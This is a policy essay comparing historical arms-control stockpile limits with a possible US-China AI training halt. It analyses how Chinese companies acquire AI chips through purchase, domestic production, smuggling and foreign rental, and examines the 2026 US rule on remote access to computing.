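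The Washington Naval Treaty forbade preparing merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, apart from strengthening their decks to carry guns of up to six inches. Japan kept to the wording by building naval support ships that shipyards could convert quickly. Two of them, laid down in 1934 and 1935, later became the light aircraft carriers *Zuihō* and *Shōhō*. Competition also moved to cruisers, since the treaty limited their size but not their number. The London treaty later limited their number too. There were no inspectors, and several Italian and Japanese cruisers weighed more than their governments admitted.

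The caps nevertheless kept the number of battleships down for about 14 years. They ended in an orderly way because a party had to give two years' notice to withdraw, and Japan gave it in December 1934. Preparation was legal throughout that period. Britain ordered two new battleships in July 1936 and laid both keels on 1 January 1937, the first day it could. Japan had begun designing the much larger *Yamato* in 1934 and laid it down in November 1937.

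### New START and the uncounted warheads

New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited some stocks but not others. Each side could deploy up to 700 long-range missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads. A separate limit of 800 covered all missile launchers and bombers, including those not deployed. Empty missile silos therefore counted toward the 800, including 50 that the United States kept in working order.

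This limit reduced the risk of a sudden expansion, because a silo takes far longer to build than to load. But the treaty put no limit on warheads in storage. The US government reported a stockpile of 3,748 warheads in September 2023, while its count under the treaty that March was 1,419. Not all of the difference was in reserve, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. But much of it was warheads that crews could have put back on missiles with room for them. Both governments knew about each other's reserves and accepted them. Stored warheads are small and easy to hide, and counting them would have required inspectors to enter some of the most secret sites in either country.

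The United States and Russia both met New START's limits by the deadline in February 2018. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, though it said it would stay within the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, so it expired on 5 February 2026.

### Iran's uranium and centrifuges

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the only one of these agreements that based a stockpile limit on a target breakout time, the time needed to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. The target was one year, up from an estimated two to three months. Iran could keep up to 300 kilograms of 3.67% enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. It could enrich uranium with up to 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, the IR-1.

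The deal needed to limit both centrifuges and enriched uranium because more of either would shorten the time needed to make a bomb's worth of material. An IR-1 centrifuge does roughly 0.9 separative work units of enrichment a year, so 5,060 machines do about 4,550. Producing enough material for a bomb takes about 5,400 units from natural uranium. Using up the permitted 300 kilograms of enriched uranium first cuts this to about 4,400, or just under a year's work. With a stock about four times larger, Iran could have started entirely from enriched material and needed only about 1,460 units, which the same machines could have done in less than four months. The roughly 10,000 machines that Iran was running before the deal could have done it in about two months.

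Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of surplus low-enriched uranium material to Russia in December 2015 and could not get it back. It moved thousands of surplus centrifuges into a hall at its Natanz site, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored them continuously. Iran could take machines out only to replace broken ones, and it could not build new IR-1s until the stored stock had fallen to 500. Because the deal let Iran draw replacements from the stockpile, Iran had no reason to keep the production line open.

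The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. The United States withdrew in May 2018 and restored sanctions. In July 2019 Iran exceeded the 300-kilogram stockpile limit and then the 3.67% enrichment limit. By the end of 2020 it was again enriching uranium with the more powerful IR-2m centrifuges it had put in storage under the deal. In July 2024 the US Secretary of State put the breakout time at one or two weeks. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025, UN sanctions returned in September, and Iran declared in October that the deal had ended.

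Monitored storage worked as long as Iran wanted the deal to continue. After that, it delayed the return of the centrifuges but did not prevent it. The storage rules did not limit the United States' own stocks and could not protect against its withdrawal, which ended the agreement.

### What carries over to chips

When an agreement did not cover preparation, the other side had no formal grounds for complaint. American officials resented the Soviet preparations of 1961, but in private they discussed them as a gap in the proposed treaty rather than a violation. Similarly, if a halt set only a training ceiling, a rival's chip purchases would not violate it.

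The arms limits that held mostly covered large things that took a long time to build. Battleships, silos and centrifuge halls are hard to hide, and so are powered data centres. Loose chips, like stored warheads, are easier to hide. A limit modelled on New START would count every data centre able to run a large cluster, including empty ones, but not chips in warehouses. It would preserve the warning time before a training run but would not limit the run's size.

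The naval ratio is the closest precedent for a cap between near-equals, whereas Iran accepted one-sided limits under heavy sanctions. But a fixed ratio can remain a grievance. Many Japanese officers never accepted the 60% limit, and their hostility contributed to Japan's decision to leave the treaty.

### Where the comparison fails

Civilian demand for chips is far larger than it was for anything these agreements limited. Battleships had no civilian use, and Iran could manage with 300 kilograms of enriched uranium because its one nuclear power station ran on Russian fuel. A cap modelled on the Iran deal, set so that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take a year, would allow about 32,000 H100-equivalents, assuming they worked as one cluster at half their peak speed. That would remove roughly 97% of the stock that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 and 99.8% of what American cloud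 companies owned. Iran gave up a similar share of its enriched uranium, but hundreds of millions of people use these chips every day.

Chips also age too fast for a building holiday. A country could not replace a battleship until it was 20 years old, so a ten-year stop left most of each fleet intact. Few of today's chips would be worth running after ten years. A ban on new chips would shrink both parties' stocks, and the party with older chips would lose them faster. Ageing also makes a hoard of chips less threatening over time. Many American warheads date from the 1980s or earlier and remain usable. By the time a chip has spent five years in storage, new ones may offer perhaps 3.7 times the computing power for the same money, if manufacturers keep improving them at the present 30% a year.

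Software undermines a fixed cap on chips in a way that none of the four agreements had to deal with. Ships improved within their tonnage, and the naval treaty allowed up to 3,000 extra tons per ship for protection against aircraft and submarines. But the owner had to do the work in a dockyard, one ship at a time. A better training method makes every chip in the country more useful at once, without changing anything an inspector could count. If the FLOP needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, then after two years 32,000 chips could reach in 41 days a capability that had first taken them a year.

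The Iran deal comes closest to an answer because it restricted research as well as stocks. It was meant to limit Iran to testing its newer centrifuge designs in small numbers for about a decade. When Iran abandoned this limit in 2019, its engineers gained experience with those machines that no later agreement could have taken away. Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research for a similar reason, but researchers can develop algorithms without building anything as conspicuous as a centrifuge. If the research limits failed, then to keep a one-year breakout time, negotiators would have to lower the chip cap every year, from 32,000 chips to about 10,700 after one year and 3,600 after two.

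## Chips bought openly, made at home or smuggled

A cap on chips requires the two sides to agree on how many chips each of them has. This is hard with China because its companies get chips through several channels, some of them hidden. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, counting Chinese-made chips, and 72% in the United States. The earlier figure of just over 5% covered only what Chinese companies owned and left out smuggled chips.

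### The stock in Hong Kong

Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which carried the report. The chips had piled up over the previous year because Beijing had mostly blocked imports that Washington had allowed.

On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200 to China, which the United States had not previously allowed, and that the US government would take 25% of the revenue. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip Washington has approved for China. Within weeks, Chinese officials told some technology companies to pause new H200 orders while Beijing settled its own policy. According to MITSMR Middle East's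 *What China's Nvidia Chip Pause Signals About the Future of AI*, one aim was to discourage the companies from stockpiling American processors before the decision.

Nvidia was nevertheless starting up H200 production for Chinese customers by the time of its March 2026 conference, according to a photo caption in Gerut (2026), *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. According to the July report in The Information, Beijing's approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. The stock in Hong Kong four months later was about three times what Beijing had reportedly been willing to let in. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and CNA also reports that small quantities reached the mainland through intermediaries.

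Beijing kept the chips out of the mainland and had earlier tried to stop companies from ordering them, which doesn't look like preparation for a breakout. A government that wanted them for a secret training run would have brought them in and put them in powered buildings, since installation takes up most of the time between having chips in a warehouse and finishing a run.

Prices support this reading. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, according to one of Reuters' sources. That is about $112,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, and roughly three times the price a year earlier. Anyone who owned chips in Hong Kong and could legally move them across the border had a strong reason to do so. An owner who leaves chips idle at such prices is either being blocked or wants something other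 than money. In this case, according to Reuters' sources, the owners were blocked by the same government that a suspicious rival would accuse of hoarding.

The rival might rightly reply that Beijing can lift the block whenever it likes. A stock with an innocent origin can still be used in a later breakout. The history explains why the chips are there, but it is weak evidence of what Beijing would do with them if a halt started to fail.

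How much a stockpile proves depends on how often parties with no plan to cheat would have one too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this explicit:

odds of a planned breach after seeing the stock = odds before × (chance of the stock if the party plans a breach ÷ chance of the stock if it does not)

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10% chance that China is planning a breach, and that a planner would build up a large stock of chips 90% of the time. If half of all honest parties in China's position would also have such a stock, seeing one raises the chance of a planned breach to only about 17%. If only one honest party in twenty would have one, the chance rises to 67%. These inputs are invented, but they show that the strength of the evidence depends on how often honest parties stockpile, which outsiders can partly observe.

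China's recent behaviour suggests that stockpiling for innocent reasons is common there. Before American controls on high-bandwidth memory took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms had built up more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory, according to Epoch AI, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. There was no training halt at the time, and the firms were preparing for a cut-off they expected.

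Chinese companies have reportedly ordered RTX Pro 5500 cards, which American rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the Chinese AI chip market at $50 billion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. The order is better evidence of demand for AI services than of a plan to break a halt, because a buyer planning to break one would rather spend $35 billion on chips better suited to training. But the choice of card is weaker evidence than it would be in an open market, because companies that cannot legally buy the best chips would order the permitted ones in either case.

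### Chips made in China

Open purchases are no longer the main source of new chips in China. The market research firm IDC counted 2.008 million AI accelerators shipped there in the first half of 2026. Nvidia supplied 678,000 of them, down 44% from a year earlier, and Huawei supplied 572,000, up from just over 300,000. According to The Standard, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon together had another 19% of the market. With Huawei, these Chinese suppliers had 47%, compared with Nvidia's 34%. IDC did not make clear whether its Nvidia figure includes smuggled chips.

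Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. IDC's count for the first half of 2026 is 38% of that 1.5 million, so Huawei would have to ship over 900,000 in the second half to reach it. That is possible, because Huawei planned its most capable model, the Ascend 950DT, for the last quarter, but the estimate could turn out to be too high. *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a Financial Times report that Huawei forecast $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026, up from $7.5 billion.

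Huawei's chips are slow by American standards. The Ascend 950DT does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million Huawei chips into 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia in 2026. They are still a large addition for China, equal to about three-quarters of the AI computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

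Export controls forbid companies to send certain goods or technology to a given country, so they can't block a chip that Huawei designs in China and China's SMIC makes on machines it already has, using memory from China's CXMT. Foreign governments can still make such a chip worse and more expensive. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and its best process in mass production packs about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that controls on chip-making equipment raise the cost of producing at the scale that frontier models need. Higher costs would not stop a government that wanted the chips enough to subsidise them, as Beijing reportedly does.

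Huawei's current output still depends partly on foreign supplies. Its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processors made by TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips for 2026 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. The other 990,000 can use Chinese memory, although 750,000 of them use a slower type. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, it could make around a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028.

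With imports cut off, China's chip stock would therefore grow by a roughly constant amount each year for a while, instead of multiplying as it did in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will get 65% of CXMT's output of this memory in 2028, so all Chinese designers might make about 1.5 million H100-equivalents that year. If American cloud companies stopped buying at the 16 million they owned at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies added 1.5 million a year to their 1.16 million, the Chinese companies would catch up in about ten years, ignoring wear. At their recent growth rate, they would catch up in less than three and a half years. During a short halt, imports and smuggling are thus a bigger threat to the leader's advantage than Chinese factories.

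Chinese factories matter more in a longer halt. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Chinese memory production rises 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about as many as American cloud companies had accumulated by the end of 2025. An agreement could prevent this only by capping production in China, which Beijing would have to accept.

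Counting chips in H100-equivalents also overstates how useful Chinese chips are for training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete the run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. It has since reportedly decided to train its next major model on Huawei chips, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. Problems with Huawei's software could shrink during a halt, because Chinese companies would keep running existing models on Ascend chips and reporting faults to Huawei, work that doesn't require large training runs.

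A halt that banned buying chips abroad but allowed home production would favour China, even if the rule looked neutral. American companies would lose most of their supply, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, while Huawei kept shipping chips. Washington could accept home production as ordinary business only if it kept the right to import.

### How many chips smugglers have brought in

Smuggled chips are the hardest to count because everyone involved has a reason to hide them. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025 comes from two methods. One starts from chips allegedly diverted before they reached their declared destination, and the other from the resale market in China.

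To estimate how many chips were diverted to China, Epoch AI added up the allegations in US indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations might be false or exaggerated and some chips might never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The last adjustment has the largest effect. Epoch AI's central assumption, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted chips, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If 200,000 chips from the known cases reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at the high detection rate and two million at the low one. The full calculation gives a median of 530,000.

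For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It also allowed for buyers who arrange their own smuggling without a reseller. This method gives a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million, which is even wider than the diversion method's range.

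The resale method follows earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where listings gave stock levels, sellers of servers claimed around 1,200 processors on average, and sellers of separate cards around 400. Together the listings implied that about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024, though the researchers considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers may exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips. Taking other reports into account, CNAS put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

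Epoch AI's comparison of the three estimates, in H100-equivalents with 90% ranges, is as follows:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

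The agreement between these totals is only limited support for them, because the estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk projected its 2025 figure from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed several CNAS assumptions for its resale method. Only the diversion method uses largely separate evidence, most of which comes from two cases that prosecutors have not proved.

The larger case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. The US Justice Department indicted several of its employees, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China through a front company. The indictment says that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 and suggests that most of the rest did too. Epoch AI counts the case as about 141,000 H100-equivalents, half the total in its database.

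The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 of them, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. If the missing 50,000 went to China, they account for 111,000 of the alleged total of 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none did, which would reduce the total to about 171,000. Convictions cover far fewer chips. A plea deal in the case of one firm, Hao Global, describes 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

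C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement documents and Asian trade data. It found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought between July 2025 and January 2026, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million in total. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, those shipments would hold a few hundred chips. C4ADS considers its findings almost certainly an understatement, but with only hundreds of chips documented, an estimate of hundreds of thousands depends heavily on assumptions.

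Over 2024 and 2025, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap of just over $3 billion consistent with smuggling. At the same chip prices, it would correspond to roughly 80,000 to 110,000 chips, or fewer after subtracting the cost of the rest of the servers. Such gaps can also arise when goods pass through a third place or when customs officers classify them differently. Still, the gap makes the lowest estimates of smuggling harder to believe.

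Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly acknowledged chip smuggling when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Huang said the company had followed US export law and had never knowingly diverted its products. He blamed a long supply chain, in which the chips went astray among the customers of its customers' customers. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that Nvidia had not found proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and that both Nvidia and the Justice Department were still investigating.

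Huang's testimony settles that smuggling occurs but not how much, since he gave no number in the reported exchanges. It also marks a change of tone for Nvidia. A year earlier, The Information had reported that DeepSeek built a model with thousands of chips that smugglers had dismantled abroad and carried into China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched", according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Huang told the senators he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough until recently. If Nvidia cannot say where tens of thousands of its chips are, a rival government relying on sellers' records could not do so either.

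### Whether breaking export law breaks a halt

A company that smuggles an Nvidia chip into China breaks American law, but whether China has also broken a halt depends on the halt's terms. Smuggling, like any other purchase, would not break a halt that only caps training. Scher and colleagues' draft requires notice and approval of every transfer, so smuggling a chip during the halt would be a breach because the agreement's technical body did not know about it, regardless of American export law.

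The two kinds of violation can therefore occur separately. If Huawei sent a thousand chips from a Chinese factory straight to an undeclared building, it would violate the draft without violating any export control. If smugglers brought in a Blackwell server during 2025 and its owner declared it when the halt began, the United States would still consider the server contraband, but the owner would have met its obligations under the halt.

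Some people would count smuggled chips as a breach even if the terms don't mention them, because a party that hides its purchases probably has something to hide. There is also a strategic reason for suspicion. CSIS argues that the weaker side in a contest gains by concealing its real capacity. It imagines China hiding large clusters at aluminium smelters, where their power use would not stand out, and warns that the United States might learn of major Chinese advances one or two years late. During a halt, a violator could finish a banned run in much less time than that.

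Secrecy is weak evidence that a Chinese buyer of smuggled chips plans to break a halt, because nearly every buyer of a Blackwell chip would be just as secretive without such a plan. Smugglers currently hide from American customs officers and prosecutors, and they would do so even if no one in China intended to break a halt. Smuggling also seems to respond to the controls. When Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, demand for smuggled chips rose, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in the next three months or so.

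A halt could give owners of smuggled chips a safe way to declare them. Today, an owner who declares a smuggled server exposes its suppliers to prosecution and may lose the next delivery. If the United States promised not to use declarations as evidence in export cases, an honest owner would have much less reason to stay silent, and the other side could infer more from silence. Congress might find such a promise hard to accept, since senators of both parties demanded at the December hearing that the government close every route.

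A second argument for counting smuggled chips, which does not depend on intent, is that a rival cannot plan around chips it does not know about. The high end of Epoch AI's range is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents above the low end, a gap larger than the total that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's other count. If one owner had the smuggled chips in a single cluster at half their peak speed, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 40 days with the low figure and about a week with the high one. The chips are almost certainly scattered among many owners, which would make a run much slower, but Washington could not be sure of this either.

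This second argument is stronger than the one from secrecy, but it applies to any uncounted chip. Undeclared chips would do the same harm if they were made in China or bought legally by an American company. The argument supports a rule that every chip must be declared, but it gives no reason to treat a violation of export law as worse than any other failure to declare.

Beijing could argue that smuggled chips should not count as a breach because export controls are one side's policy. China never agreed to them, and Washington changes them often. An H200 that reached Shenzhen in the summer of 2025 was contraband, but an identical one that arrived a year later with an American licence was legal. If the halt defined a breach by American law, Washington could put China in violation by issuing a regulation, or end the violation by withdrawing one. The Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act,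 two bills with support from both parties, would add controls on chip exports.

American politicians also use "evasion" more broadly than the law does. In opening the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, listed smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access together as ways to "evade or outright violate" US controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Remote access had generally been legal until new US restrictions in November 2026. A breach defined by what Washington regards as evasion would be even harder to predict than one defined by US regulations.

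The United States would probably not accept a rule that treats evading export controls as a breach of the halt if the rule were applied to American companies. If Beijing restored its suspended export controls on gallium and an American manufacturer then bought the metal through a broker who had evaded them, few people in Washington would agree that the United States had broken the halt.

Timing also weakens the accusation, because the large trade in smuggled chips began well before anyone could have been trying to defeat a halt. A CNAS analysis from late 2023 described the volume as relatively low, and by 2024 several newspapers had found dozens of dealers selling controlled chips in China. These dealers, their suppliers and their customers would still be there when a halt began, so shipments would keep arriving for a while even if the Chinese government had decided to comply in full. A rule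 that treated each smuggled chip as a breach would therefore need a starting date and a count of the chips already in the country.

A sudden increase after that date would be more telling, but current methods could easily miss it. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is three times its median for 2024, yet the ranges overlap so much that even this increase is uncertain. Prices might give a quicker signal. In October 2026, Blackwell servers in China were offered for more than 20 million yuan each, over three times the price of an H200 server. A sharp fall in price during a halt could mean that smugglers were bringing in far more chips, or that demand had dropped because training had stopped.

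It would also be hard to hold Beijing responsible for smuggling, since a halt binds governments and the known smugglers are mostly private companies and brokers, many of them outside China. The evidence that Beijing directs them is thin, and its restrictions on H200 imports suggest that it doesn't want unlimited American chips. But it tolerates the trade. According to Epoch AI, selling chips that the United States has banned for export is not illegal within China. If Beijing signed a halt that required owners to declare their chips but left the trade in undeclared ones legal, Washington would have a complaint about the Chinese government's own conduct, even if it couldn't prove that Beijing directed the smugglers.

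## Chips rented in foreign data centres

Chinese companies that cannot import chips or buy smuggled ones can still rent them abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies were renting about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres at the end of 2025, more than they had from any other single source. Because these chips never enter China and belong to someone else, they do not appear in customs records or in counts of Chinese-owned chips.

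### Training on someone else's chips

The customer signs a contract to rent a number of chips for anywhere from an hour to several years. The operator provides the building, electricity, cooling and network. The customer's engineers, who may be thousands of kilometres away, copy their code and training data to the site over the internet, start the run and monitor it. The chips periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment, so that a breakdown doesn't destroy weeks of work. When the run ends, the engineers download the final weights.

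The finished model is easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored as 8-bit numbers, takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under 15 minutes. The customer can then run the model on its own chips in its own country.

A data centre's "operator" may be several firms. One may own the building and another the chips, while others guard the site, control the logins or use the computing, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). A company from Singapore could own chips in Malaysia and rent them to a company in Beijing. If the United States and China agreed to a halt, they would have to decide whose chips these were.

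### Owner, host and user

American export rules have at different times counted chips by owner, by host country and by user. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, barred shipments of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China or Macau. The rule did not expressly mention renting. Chinese companies therefore appeared able to rent time abroad on the advanced chips they could not own, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Counting by owner has practical advantages, because purchases leave invoices and ownership changes slowly, but it attributes every rented chip to its owner rather than to the company using it.

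The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 counted chips by the country that hosted them. It put dozens of countries, including India, Israel and Poland, under national caps on the computing power their data centres could import, as Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes. Operators could import more if they qualified for a special certificate. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Counting by host country makes inspection easier because inspectors can visit a data centre and return to the same place later. But in a halt between two powers, a chip in Malaysia would count towards neither power's total, even if an American company owned it and a Chinese company trained on it.

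The rule that replaced it in November 2026 is based on who uses the computing. This is closest to what a training ceiling is about, but users are the hardest to count. They can change overnight, several can share a chip, and a customer may be acting for someone else.

For the 100,000 chips of an imaginary Singapore company, standing in Malaysia and rented to a Chinese one, the three methods give these results:

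| Count by | Country credited with the chips | What the count misses | Risk of counting twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Singapore | Who is training | Low, unless a subsidiary and its parent both report the chips |
| Host | Malaysia | Who is training and who can move the chips | Low |
| User | China | Chips between tenants, and clients behind an intermediary | High if several tenants share a chip |

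Counting rented chips by user instead of by owner changes the balance between the two powers considerably. By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese companies own about 1.8 million H100-equivalents and American cloud companies own 16 million, a lead of almost nine to one. If every rented chip belonged to an American cloud company, counting by user would shift 1.03 million to the Chinese total and cut the lead to just over five to one, without anyone buying or shipping a chip. Washington would have reason to count China's chips by user and its own by owner, which would include the rented chips in both totals.

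A training ceiling has to apply to whoever uses the chips, even when the chips are abroad. Otherwise a company could rent chips in Malaysia to train a model that its government had promised not to allow at home. Ownership matters more for what happens after the halt, because the owner regains use of the chips when the lease ends. A party worried about a breakout will also want to know where the chips are, because the host government can cut the power whatever the contract says.

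### The American rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) announced the new rule in a press release dated 15 November. Its stated aim was to stop foreign buyers from getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements" in third countries. BIS put the text on display the next day, and the rule took effect on 19 November.

A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to pass them on abroad, if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to a company from a listed country. The list consists of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is based in a listed country. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the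 number format. An H100 scores 1,980 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of 750.

Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one customer over several connected sites, because capacity in linked data centres is counted together. The rule also covers chips already in place, so a foreign data centre needs authorisation to start using them for restricted customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers have to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether companies or people from listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping. A Chinese company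 also cannot avoid the rule by hiring someone else to do the training, because the rule covers firms that train or supply models for companies from listed countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt, but the rule requires monthly reports on those shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a new licence requirement, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

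Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts a user sees, are exempt from the limit on serving companies from listed countries if they do nothing else and their operators meet a reporting requirement. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* notes that the exemption excludes systems that generate new content or contain a model that can.

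In early December 2026 the rule was in force, but its effect on Chinese tenants was still unclear. Data centres that already served them above the threshold had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS decides applications case by case and was accepting comments on the rule until 19 January. Nvidia had tried a cruder limit earlier in November, telling operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. If that share is measured in chips, an operator with 100,000 H100s could still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese customers, about 65 times the BIS threshold.

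BIS also claims that renting to Chinese companies was already illegal. It now interprets the 2023 phrase "for an entity" to cover chips that a third country imports to sell computing to China. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes past BIS advice that the service of providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" its regulations, and notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over such services. The law firm says the rule appears to expand the agency's authority.

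A halt could run into the same dispute, with worse consequences. If its terms forbade a party to "acquire" AI chips and one party rented 200,000 of them, the other could decide two years later that renting had always counted as acquiring and declare itself released from the agreement. The two rival powers would have no court or regulator to ask, as companies in Singapore and Shenzhen do when they need to know what "for an entity" means. Negotiators could prevent this by including one sentence on whether a lease counts.

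### Why the American threshold would not fit a strict halt

The threshold of 12 million units corresponds to 1.5 × 10^18 8-bit operations a second. At 50% utilisation, the time needed to reach the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft is

10^24 ÷ (1.5 × 10^18 × 0.5) ≈ 1.33 million seconds, or about 15 days

A Chinese company could therefore rent up to the limit without anyone needing a licence and complete a run at the draft's ceiling about every two weeks. A year-long run would reach 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about six times the training compute that Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

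The American limit is reasonable for export control. A run of 10^27 FLOP on the same chips would take about 42 years, so a tenant below the limit cannot train anything near the frontier. BIS can leave ordinary customers alone and concentrate on the few that rent thousands of chips. Enforcing a halt with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would require watching much smaller tenants. The draft's inspection threshold of 16 H100s equals about 253,000 units, roughly one forty-seventh of the American limit.

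The American limit also applies to speed, whereas a ceiling on training applies to total FLOP. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten operators whose sites are not linked. If BIS treats the sites as separate, none of the ten would need a licence, and the company could finish ten runs at the draft's ceiling in about 17 days. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so under the usual meaning of those terms it would not restrict a Chinese company that rented chips in Virginia. A halt would have to cover such rentals.

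The recommender exemption would be riskier still, because the owner could switch the chips to training. A cluster of 100,000 H100s used to recommend videos on a Chinese social media platform could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about 117 days.

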